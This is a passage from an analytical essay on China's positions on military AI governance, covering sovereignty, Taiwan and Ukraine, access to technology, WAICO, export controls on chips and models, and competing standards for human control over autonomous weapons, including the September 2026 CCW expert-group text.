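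China also wants each state to regulate its own military AI. Under the "tiered and categorized regulation" that the ministry proposed in 2021, governments would sort their systems by risk, and the ministry names no outside body to review the results. This is not unusual. The Pentagon governs autonomous weapons through its own directive, and states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions review the legality of new weapons themselves. Disagreements arise when other states ask for proof of compliance, because a government can easily portray an inspection as an intrusion on its sovereignty.

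The Chinese wording differs most from that of most Western governments on ethics. The ministry asks countries to "uphold the common values of humanity" and, in the same sentence, to "observe national or regional ethical norms" when they develop and use weapons. It does not explain which prevails if they conflict. Because the ministry requires every new weapon to comply with international humanitarian law, this ambiguity matters for ethical limits that go beyond that law. The ICRC, for example, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, partly on ethical grounds. A government whose own norms permit such weapons could cite the clause on national norms to justify keeping them.

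There is a reasonable case for the clause, since no court or council has authority over ethics and many governments resent rules that Europeans or Americans wrote and then presented as universal. The case is stronger for hospitals and schools than for weapons. A country's medical software mostly affects people who live under its norms, whereas its weapons are usually used against people elsewhere, who had no part in choosing them.

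Finally, China wants all states to make the rules together, preferably at the UN, and objects when groups of allies make them. The declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 began with a smaller group of states. According to the summary in AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), states that endorse it undertake to test systems rigorously, train staff and oversee how the systems are used. China has not endorsed it, but the declaration is a weak example of exclusion because any state may join and it places no obligations on those that do not.

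The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which include Russia but not China, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) whose export they will control. A country outside the group may be unable to buy something because of a list it had no say in.

Chinese-led texts also treat sovereignty as the starting point for cooperation on AI. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security body that includes China and Russia, agreed to build a partner mechanism for AI "on the basis of respecting national sovereignty", as quoted in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. In the same sentence, they agreed to coordinate their governance rules and technical standards. Common standards reduce each member's freedom to set its own, so how far the mechanism respects sovereignty depends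 a good deal on who writes them.

### The Taiwan Strait

The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan, an island democracy of about 23 million people, but claims it as part of China. The UN Charter forbids states to use force "in their international relations". For Beijing, its claim to Taiwan determines how that rule applies, and China's 2005 Anti-Secession Law treats Taiwan as an internal affair left over from the civil war. Article 8 of the law provides for "non-peaceful means" if separatists bring about Taiwan's secession, if major incidents would lead to it, or if the possibilities for peaceful reunification run out. In an August 2022 white paper, China said it would strive for peaceful reunification but would not renounce force.

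On this reading, much of the 2021 position paper does not apply to the Strait. The PLA's use of an AI advantage against Taipei would not undermine the sovereignty of "other countries", because Beijing does not count Taiwan as one. The clause against using military AI to start a war is harder to set aside, because a civil war is also a war. The general policy of "striking only after being attacked", which China restated in its 2025 arms control white paper, is also harder to set aside. The triggers in Article 8 are political, and a vote in Taiwan's legislature could arguably meet the first of them without any use of force. Chinese officials answer that force would be a response to separatists and their foreign backers, who they say are upsetting the peace, but this stretches the idea of an attack to include a change of legal status.

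Beijing regards all arms sales to Taiwan as interference in its internal affairs, so under its principle of non-interference the blame falls on anyone who helps the island defend itself. In June 2024 the United States approved the sale to Taiwan of about $360 million of loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving on a target. Washington takes no position on sovereignty over the island but insists on a peaceful settlement, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 provides for the supply of defensive arms. Some international lawyers argue that the ban on the use of force protects any government that has long held a territory in peace, whether or not others recognise it. Most governments, including European ones, avoid taking a position on this because they recognise Beijing and trade with both sides.

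Calling the Taiwan dispute internal would not free the PLA from the law of war. Distinction, proportionality and precautions apply in civil wars too, largely as customary law. The CCW has also covered internal conflicts since its parties amended it in 2001, a change China accepted in 2003. But under the same amendment, no one may invoke the convention to affect a government's responsibility to defend "national unity and territorial integrity" by all legitimate means. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore limit how the PLA used them against Taiwan, but not its decision to attack. Even that limit is uncertain, because the amendment lets later protocols set their own scope. Taiwan has more at stake than almost anyone in whether the instrument the expert group is now drafting will cover internal conflicts, but it has no seat in the talks.

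### Ukraine

China has recognised Ukraine, a UN member, since 1991, so Beijing does not treat the war there as an internal matter. The war brings two of the GSI's commitments into conflict. The second is to respect every country's territorial integrity, including Ukraine's, while the fourth is to take every country's "legitimate security concerns" seriously, and Russia says its concern is NATO.

China has affirmed both. The day after the invasion, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that respect for sovereignty applied to Ukraine, but that Russia's legitimate demands deserved a proper response after five rounds of NATO enlargement. China repeated both positions in its twelve-point position on a political settlement, published in February 2023, three days after the Concept Paper. The first point calls for respect for sovereignty, and the second opposes seeking security by expanding military blocs.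 China does not call for Russia to withdraw its troops in any of the twelve points.

One way to reconcile the commitments is to say that a state's fears deserve attention in negotiations but never entitle it to take territory. Some of China's conduct fits this reading, since China did not recognise Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 or of four more Ukrainian regions in 2022. Other conduct suggests that China treats Russia's fears as a partial excuse for the invasion. Chinese spokespeople declined to call Russia's attack an invasion, and China abstained in March 2022 when the General Assembly demanded a withdrawal.

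China describes its refusal to say who started the war in Ukraine as neutrality, which leaves it free to mediate, and it did send an envoy to Kyiv and Moscow. A mediator may reasonably avoid assigning blame. But in 2021 China asked all states never to use military AI to start a war, and Russian and Ukrainian forces have since fielded drones whose software keeps tracking a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. If China will not say who started this war, it is hard to see how it would apply its 2021 request to a future one.

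Wang rejected any comparison between Taiwan and Ukraine in March 2022, telling reporters that Taiwan was China's internal affair and Ukraine a dispute between two countries. That is consistent with Beijing's premise about Taiwan, but he also concedes that Ukraine is a country with borders, which makes the silence about who crossed those borders more awkward.

China's respect for its neighbours' security concerns also has limits. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for Japanese forces to join a conflict in support of an ally. Japan's nearest island lies about 110 kilometres from Taiwan. Beijing treated the remark as gross interference and did not discuss whether the concern was legitimate. China thus places sovereignty above a neighbour's security concerns over territory it claims,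 but takes both into account in the case of Ukraine.

### A right to technology

The development strand of Chinese policy also starts from the idea that states are equal. If every country has an equal right to develop, a rich country that withholds technology from a poor one is holding it back. Under the last heading of its 2021 position paper, the ministry linked this claim to arms control. It called for help for developing countries and asked states to keep regulating military uses while removing "man-made barriers" and protecting everyone's right to "technological progress and peaceful uses".

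"Peaceful uses" is a term from nuclear diplomacy. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted international inspectors. In return, the treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Developing countries have long complained that suppliers enforce the restrictions but neglect this right.

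China took up that complaint in the General Assembly. On 24 December 2021, eleven days after China presented the position paper in Geneva, the Assembly adopted China's resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The resolution urges states to promote exchanges of materials, equipment and technology for peaceful purposes, and not to keep restrictions that are incompatible with their treaty obligations. It also asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views.

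The United States and its European allies voted against the resolution. They feared that it would discredit the Wassenaar Arrangement and similar groups, which coordinate export controls to keep dangerous goods from states and terrorists seeking weapons. The vote was a modest success for China, since only about two-fifths of the UN's members supported the text. The resolution covers technology in general, and AI lacks the safeguards that apply to nuclear technology. The right to peaceful nuclear technology comes with a promise not to build nuclear weapons and inspections to verify it. No state has made an equivalent promise about military AI, and China has not suggested that access to chips or models should depend on one.

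In later texts China presented access mostly as a matter of development. The Global AI Governance Initiative, reprinted in the Chinese government's *Contribution by China* (2025) to a UN science commission, opens with the familiar vision of common and cooperative security and gives development and security equal weight. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on building AI capacity with the support of more than 140 countries, according to Gong Ke, a Chinese engineer whom Lin and Chen (2026) interviewed for the state-run *Global Times*. China then formed a working group with Zambia at the UN to train people from developing countries. Gong divides the gap between rich and poor countries into uneven access to hardware and uneven skills. Training helps with skills, but the dispute with Washington is mostly about hardware.

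### Shanghai, July 2026

Xi brought the two strands together in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI Governance*, Xi (2026) called for open innovation, secure and controllable AI, respect for the diversity of civilisations, and governance by consensus with an important role for the UN. On security, he objected to governments that stretch the idea of national security too far on AI, and to "placing one country's security over that of others".

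The complaint about overstretching goes back to the 2021 position paper. The objection to putting one country's security first slightly rewords the GSI's principle of indivisible security. Chinese diplomats had recommended that idea as a restraint on armies, but Xi used it here to argue against trade restrictions, and none of his four proposals concerned weapons.

China offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, the same number that the Concept Paper offered to security professionals. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and give 30 countries the use of an AI system for weather warnings.

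Xi also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had "come into being". Premier Li Qiang had proposed it at the same conference a year earlier. Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July, and eight more joined within weeks, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European standards project based in China. The members are mostly Asian, African and Latin American. The United States, the EU states, Japan and India did not join. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The agreement needed only three ratifications to take effect. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as the date it did so, by which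 time it had 38 signatories.

The agreement's most important provision for military AI is Article 3, which limits the organisation to civilian AI (Magliveras, 2026). Kazakhstan's summary of the agreement, in Zakon.kz's *Казахстан стал учредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества по искусственному интеллекту*, also refers to "exclusively" civil purposes. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, finds no such limit in the preceding article, on the organisation's purposes. The 2021 position paper treated access and military restraint as parts of one subject, but the institution China has built five years later covers only access. The functions Magliveras lists include matching supply with demand, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source projects, but not checking whether members put what they receive to military use.

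WAICO is also hard to reconcile with the principle that all states should make the rules at the UN. Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system, whose founders drafted the terms before others could join. China makes roughly the same complaint about Western groupings. It responds that WAICO's membership is open to every state and that the organisation exists partly to support UN work. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. In *WAICO emerges* (2026), András Hárs, a Hungarian lecturer in international law, notes that Guterres did not go as far as endorsing the organisation. Hárs also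 found no discussion of human rights in public statements about WAICO, beyond general references to safe AI.

The members of WAICO's council must seek consensus, but if every effort fails they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. In Geneva, where the subject is weapons, China insists on consensus with no such fallback. A government can defend both positions, since a member loses less by being outvoted on training courses than on its arsenal. But together they mean that China's attachment to consensus depends on what is at stake rather than on a general principle of sovereign equality.

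### Are export controls arms control?

The United States responds to the Chinese claim by arguing that no one can separate peaceful uses from military ones at the point of sale. Chips that train a model to read X-rays can also train one to find missile launchers in satellite images, and a model that writes software for a bank can write it for an army. Once the chips are in a foreign data centre, the seller cannot see how they are used. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments can control them more easily than software, which anyone can copy. On this view, controls on chips serve the same purpose as controls on missile engines.

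The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019 and restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, citing national security both times. The think tank MERICS describes the 2022 controls as an attempt to limit China's capabilities in advanced semiconductors and supercomputing. The Commerce Department said at the time that China was using these items to build weapons of mass destruction, speed up military planning and improve autonomous military systems.

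The premise about dual use is sound, but the label "arms control" is more doubtful. Arms control usually means limits that rivals accept on their own forces, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972, whereas export controls restrict only the customer. American officials have also explained the policy in terms that go beyond weapons. Three weeks before the 2022 rules, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said of advanced chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". That is close to the "absolute military advantage" that China asked states to forgo.

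In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The arrangement differs from controls on missile parts, which governments do not normally license to rivals for a share of the proceeds.

Some allies have also been unenthusiastic. The American rules cover foreign goods made with American technology, and Geopolitechs describes how they kept the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to Chinese customers. The Dutch and Japanese governments introduced their own controls in 2023, after American pressure. This extraterritorial reach gives China its strongest sovereignty argument, since Washington was in effect deciding on trade between two other countries.

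China has responded to the controls with both criticism and industrial policy. It describes them as an effort to preserve technological hegemony by breaking up supply chains, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026). It is also trying to make them irrelevant. Chen and Gu's *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), a *Global Times* feature, quotes the founder of the chip designer Moore Threads, who calls computing power a question of "strategic initiative". InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reports that Huawei showed a system linking many of its own chips at the Shanghai conference, and that Nvidia told investors its exclusion from China's data-centre market had helped competitors build up their own customers and developers.

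Chinese officials rarely explain how they distinguish legitimate control from overstretching. They do accept some control as legitimate, since the 2021 position paper asks states to reduce the "proliferation risks" of military AI. China's own restrictions are the best evidence of where they draw the line.

### China's own list

China has used export controls against foreign militaries for some time. In October 2025 it announced controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and said it would normally refuse licences to military users. It also promised closer review of exports related to advanced chips and to AI with military potential, according to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025). Some of the rules covered goods made abroad with as little as 0.1% Chinese content by value. According to Geopolitechs, American practice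 "clearly" inspired an earlier clause on foreign-made goods in China's general regulations on dual-use exports.

*Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* (Cui, 2025) notes that the announcement came ten days after the United States extended its own restrictions to companies half owned by blacklisted firms. The timing allowed China to present its measures as a response. China suspended most of them a month later as part of a trade truce. In January 2026, while the quarrel over Takaichi's remarks continued, it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military. In both cases, China relied on the argument Washington makes about chips, that a state may refuse to supply technology that would strengthen an army it distrusts.

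On 16 October 2026 the ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed 40 additions to China's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. Fourteen of the 40 would be banned outright and 26 would need licences, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The ministries took comments until 15 November. In the meantime exporters must register every transfer, even one already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for this in earlier revisions.

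The commerce ministry's reasons resemble those given in Washington. In Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, its spokesperson warned that AI able to write and modify malicious code could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems, and that in the wrong hands it could threaten "the shared security of humanity". The ministry's stated concern is non-state actors and "malicious entities", whereas the American concern is a rival army. The draft nevertheless covers agents designed for national defence, as Shivam (2026) notes in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

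Some of the thresholds seem inconsistent with the stated purpose. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the controls would cover the core technology of models that are trained on "important data" and either have at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, or rank among the world's top ten on measures including performance, usage and safety. Size and performance are rough guides to danger, but usage measures popularity. The same announcement covers solar panels and gene therapies, and one consultant told the newspaper that Beijing was targeting industries where China "holds a growing edge". Chinese diplomats would probably have called an American list overstretching if it had included the ten most popular models.

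The controls differ from a simple policy of denial mainly in how they treat open-source work. They would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New exports that involve open-source development, or joint research overseas, would receive automatic licences on registration. Developing countries would therefore continue to receive free Chinese models, which are the most tangible part of China's promise of access there. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in the summer of 2026 for anyone to download, has 2.8 trillion parameters and so exceeds the size threshold.

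The American approach has been similar on this point. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the weights (learned parameters) of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure that also appears in the Chinese draft. The rule exempted open models. The Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025.

The exemption also weakens the security argument. Any army can download an open model and adapt it, so a government that feared military misuse above all would have restricted open models first. Beijing appears to have decided that the influence and goodwill these models bring outweigh that risk, at least for models already released. That is a reasonable judgement, but China accuses others of getting the same kind of trade-off between security and commerce wrong.

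The draft creates a further problem for the countries it is meant to reassure. A foreign hospital or ministry could still use a restricted Chinese model through a website or programming interface, which the controls do not cover. Installing the model on its own servers would count as an export and could need a licence, while installing it on servers that the Chinese provider owns abroad could qualify for automatic approval. Access would therefore be easiest when the Chinese company owns the servers. In practice, sovereignty over AI would mean having a model that a state could inspect, modify and keep running during a dispute with Beijing. A state that wanted such a model would depend on an open release or a Chinese export licence.

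## Human control over autonomous weapons

China's most specific proposals on military AI concern autonomous weapons. In the 2021 position paper, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called on states to keep weapon systems under human control and to try to ensure that people can suspend them at any time. Few governments object to the general idea, but states disagree about what counts as control, when people must exercise it, and which weapons allow so little of it that states should ban them.

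### China's two categories

In April 2018 China gave the expert group a position paper listing five features of lethal autonomous weapons, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. On 13 April its delegation told the group that China wanted a short protocol against fully autonomous weapons. According to campaigners' notes, the ban would have covered only the use of these weapons, so states could still have developed and built them. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 likewise banned only the use of poison gas, and the major powers kept stockpiles for decades afterwards.

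China replaced that position in 2022 with a division into two categories. In the working paper it submitted that August, China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five basic characteristics of the unacceptable kind:

1. **Lethality:** the weapon carries a sufficient lethal payload and has the means to use it.
2. **Autonomy:** there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
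3. **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, there is no way to stop it.
4. **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
5. **Evolution:** it learns from its environment and expands its own functions beyond what people expected.

The ban would apply only to weapons with all five characteristics. For systems with "all of the five characteristics", China suggested that states could work towards a legal instrument modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. But it also wrote that the characteristics should not be "limited to" these five, which leaves some doubt about the ban's scope. Further characteristics might be extra conditions, which would narrow the ban, or separate grounds for a ban, which would widen it. The phrase "all of the five" fits the narrow reading better.

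In 2018 China used the five features to define all lethal autonomous weapons, so a machine that lacked one of them did not count as one. In 2022 it used them to describe only the unacceptable kind and left the general definition open. The 2022 wording also no longer limited the ban to use. But China may still have had something close to its 2018 ban in mind, because the blinding-laser protocol forbids only use and transfer, not development, and the working paper mentions research separately, as a matter for "self-restraint".

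China says an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous as long as it is always under human control, meaning that people can rely on it, suspend it at any time, and use it in line with distinction, proportionality and precaution. Under the tiered regulation that China had already proposed in 2021, each state would choose its own measures for such weapons according to its "national situation".

China argues for keeping the ban narrow. It divides an attack into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and says that autonomy in some of these steps need not make a weapon indiscriminate. It therefore contends that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defences and restrict peaceful technology. In its view, a reconnaissance drone that flies itself raises no humanitarian concern because the autonomy plays no part in killing. China also asked the expert group to distinguish offensive weapons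 from defensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people, but it did not propose different rules for them.

China's November 2025 working paper did not restate the five features, but the Lieber Institute found the threshold requiring all five unchanged in China's contributions through that year's sessions. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes China's position over the years as "strategically ambiguous". At the Review Conference in November 2026, China was among the states that expressed support or readiness for a new protocol, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of Guardian reporting.

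### Judgment, control and two tiers of rules

American policy refers to human judgment, while China refers to human control. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the expert group in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting, and that judgment does not require manual control. A ship's captain who sets a gun to shoot down incoming missiles automatically has exercised judgment about when and where to use it, even though nobody aims the individual shots.

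The directive defines an autonomous weapon much as UN texts do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), US policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to many news reports. Senior officials must approve them before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions, including for supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets a person has already selected. A bill before the US Congress uses nearly the same definition and includes systems that find possible targets and present them to an operator.

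President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, according to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, in which the Indian news agency IANS summarizes Washington Post reporting.

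American delegates in Geneva resisted making human control a legal standard. The favoured phrase in the drafts was "context-appropriate human judgment and control". *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, says the United States objected in 2025 that the term was new and that humanitarian law did not require it. The United States also opposed combining judgment and control because states understand the words differently. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that in March 2026 it again rejected fixed thresholds that might constrain operations.

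Most European governments favour a two-tier model, in which states ban autonomous weapons they could never use lawfully and regulate the rest. Seven of them, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, proposed a version in July 2022 that would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. For other autonomous weapons, states would have to ensure appropriate human control, keep people accountable and reduce the risks.

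The same governments differ over how quickly to turn the model into law. In September 2025 France, Germany and 12 other NATO members were among 42 states that declared the draft elements ready for negotiation, but Britain did not join them, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Austria wants a binding protocol as soon as possible. Yet Antena 3 lists France and Germany among the countries that argued for a non-binding agreement in November 2026.

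Since 2021, the Red Cross has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Its latest proposals would also restrict the remaining weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A house can become a lawful target if an enemy commander moves in, but a sensor may not provide the understanding of the situation needed to recognise this. The Red Cross also wants limits on where and how long these weapons operate, and people who can supervise them and switch them off.

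China's two categories fit the same model, and the American position broadly does too. On 3 September 2026 the US delegate said that a revised draft dealt well with "the need to both identify prohibitions and develop a regulatory framework", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The disagreement is over which weapons belong in the first tier and how much the second tier adds to existing law.

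### The text of 4 September 2026

The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. That afternoon, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and delegates finished early the next morning. The main part of the report is the set of elements that the group's mandate required, and these are not binding.

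Paragraph 25 defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the lawyer Aurel Sari, traces how the wording loosened. The 2024 draft had "integrated combination", drafts in the following two years had "functionally integrated", and the final version requires only that the components be "operating together". Sari doubts In den Bosch's statement that the meaning had not changed. Under the earlier wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work, which would exclude a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. But in a modern network, one sensor may find a target, another confirm it and a third direct the missile,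 and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari warns that radars and computers that are not weapons might now need the legal review that states give to new weapons.

According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair stated his own reading of the definition before the adoption. Under that reading, the test is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The group considered definitions based on a system's purpose or main function and did not adopt them. The chair also distinguished an attack on a specific group that people have identified, such as a particular formation, from an attack on a category. A weapon that is given only a category, such as armoured vehicles, and identifies on its own which objects belong to it still falls within the definition.

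After a long argument over the order of the words, states agreed that they need "control and human judgment" to comply with the law. The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) still used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It also moved the phrase from the part that restates existing law to the part on measures specific to autonomous weapons (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*), which partly met the American objection that existing law contains no such standard. In the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. In the final phrase it describes only "judgment", so a government could argue that control may come from software limits that an engineer set months earlier.

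Türkiye recorded a similar interpretation before joining the consensus. It said that the wording creates no standard beyond existing law and that people need not have constant direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. It added that a weapon may act on its own within mission parameters that a person has authorised.

#### What the United States and Russia removed

The United States and Russia had sounded satisfied until the last day of the talks. On 3 September the US delegate described the remaining problems as mainly technical legal ones, and Russia's called the draft a step in the right direction. But on 4 September Reuters reported that both had proposed late changes and deletions, although most countries supported the draft (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). A senior diplomat said the American position had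 hardened over six months, and two diplomats said Washington had formally approached at least six governments for support.

The Post, as summarised by IANS, reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text that day, after the UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left at the organisers' request. Each delegation had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many as many other countries. The Post's account and Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) together give these losses:

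- the requirement that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- references to explainability and traceability, which help people work out why a system chose a target and who is responsible;
- a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack;
- the duty to take ethical considerations into account;
- references to the design and development of the weapons;
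- references to international law in general, where only humanitarian law remained.

The United States argued for such cuts on the ground that a legal text must describe the law correctly. Predictability and reliability are not terms of humanitarian law, and the United States has not joined some of the treaties that other delegations had in mind. If states accepted "must" in a non-binding paper, other governments might later cite it as proof of a customary rule, which is also why Türkiye entered its reservation. The weakness of the argument is that the group's mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, which can add to the law and is useful mainly as a reminder if it only repeats existing duties.

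The duties behind some of the deleted words still apply. The law still requires a commander to judge whether an attack is proportionate, which is impossible without being able to predict roughly what the weapon will hit. Removing the human review of targets is more serious, because lawyers disagree about how much of that review a machine may do.

Not all the cuts came from the United States or Russia. On 3 September, in den Bosch himself dropped a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing and other issues. Some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that replacing it with "should" would weaken states' existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion. Switzerland called the remaining text a "minimum substantive basis" and urged delegations not to dilute it further. The text became weaker the next day, and nobody blocked it.

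#### What China asked for

China's role on the final night is hard to establish. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", and Austria later spoke of "a few delegations". Neither accuses China, but it could still have supported some of the cuts.

China's public requests were mostly about procedure. A week later, at a meeting to prepare for the Review Conference, its delegate welcomed the report, supported further rules for emerging technologies within the CCW, and asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria asked at the same meeting for a mandate to negotiate a protocol. Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to decide its own forms and methods of human control. China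 had made a similar proposal for acceptable weapons in 2022.

The text includes some of what China asked for in 2022. Its definition is limited to weapons that kill, and its rules rest on humanitarian law. However, the definition does not require that a weapon be impossible to terminate or able to evolve, two of the features by which China had defined these weapons in 2018. China therefore joined a consensus on a far wider definition than its own. This was a small concession, because the new definition does not in itself ban the weapons it covers. States agreed to restrict systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law and to require human control and judgment for the rest.

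### Three systems under five standards

The standards are easier to compare when applied to particular weapons. Suppose a crew sends a loitering munition to circle over a ten-kilometre square for an hour and dive on any air-defence radar it detects. Nobody confirms the specific radar it attacks, but the crew can call the munition back until a few seconds before impact.

China would find this weapon acceptable because people can stop it and it does not kill at random. But militaries want autonomy largely for places where an enemy jams communications, and there the crew could no longer suspend the munition. It would then become unacceptable in mid-flight, unless its software made it return or crash harmlessly when it lost contact. The 2021 position paper calls only for "efforts" to ensure suspension, which may be meant to allow for lost contact.

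Being able to recall a weapon is also different from knowing what it is about to hit. The duty to verify a target applies to the specific object under attack. In an example from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not settle whether a sensor has found a launcher or an ice-cream van. Sari (2026) divides the duty into gathering information, judging its reliability, classifying the object in law and establishing that this is the object in question, and concludes that nobody can complete all of this at the moment of launch. A crew that can recall a munition but sees no picture from it has control in the Chinese sense but cannot check the target.

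In the second case, a commander releases fifty armed drones over a valley to destroy armoured vehicles. The drones share sensor data and divide the targets among themselves. They have no link to the commander, so nobody can recall them, but they fly for only thirty minutes and cannot leave the valley.

This swarm does not fit clearly into either category of the Chinese scheme. Nobody can suspend it, so it is not acceptable, but it attacks only armoured vehicles and does not learn, so it is not unacceptable either. Under the American directive, it is an autonomous weapon that senior officials could approve if it finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stops when it cannot. Under the European proposal, its status depends on whether the valley, the time limit and the choice of target count as human control. A government that thinks they do would regulate the swarm,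 while one that thinks control must continue after launch would ban it.

If scouts had found one column of tanks and the commander had sent the swarm against that column alone, the United States could call the swarm semi-autonomous. On the chair's reading, the September definition would probably not cover it either. The change would matter less to China, which is concerned with whether the drones can be recalled, because they still could not be.

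In the third case, software combines drone video with intercepted phone signals and lists buildings it recommends striking. An officer has about ten seconds for each and approves nearly all of them. Militaries are bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh civilian harm, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces found almost 1,000 targets with help from an Anthropic chatbot, according to an IANS summary of earlier Post reporting. They found one every minute and a half on average, though many people presumably shared the work.

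None of the five standards classifies this system as an autonomous weapon as long as an officer has to approve each strike. China's 2021 call for human control is general, and the ministry does not specify how much time or information the person in control must have. However, under the chair's reading of paragraph 25, if the system could fire by itself with the approval step switched off in its settings, it would be capable of engaging targets without a person. It could then fall within the definition even while an officer still approves each strike.

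| Standard | Loitering munition that the crew can recall | Swarm that nobody can recall | Decision-support system with approval in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Acceptable while the recall link works | In neither category | Outside both categories; the general 2021 call for human control applies |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous, under an operator's supervision; permissible, usually after senior review | Autonomous; permissible after senior review if it keeps to limits of time and area | Semi-autonomous if it is part of a weapon system; no senior review |
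| European proposal, 2022 | Regulation | Ban or regulation, depending on whether limits set before launch count as control | Not covered |
| Red Cross | Permissible against radars, with limits; ban if it targets people | Fails the demand for supervision and a way to switch it off; ban if it targets people or is unpredictable | Not an autonomous weapon |
| September 2026 text | Covered; needs control and human judgment | Covered; needs control and human judgment, with room to argue that limits set before launch suffice | Not covered, unless the system can fire without the officer |

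### Does the Chinese ban cover anything?

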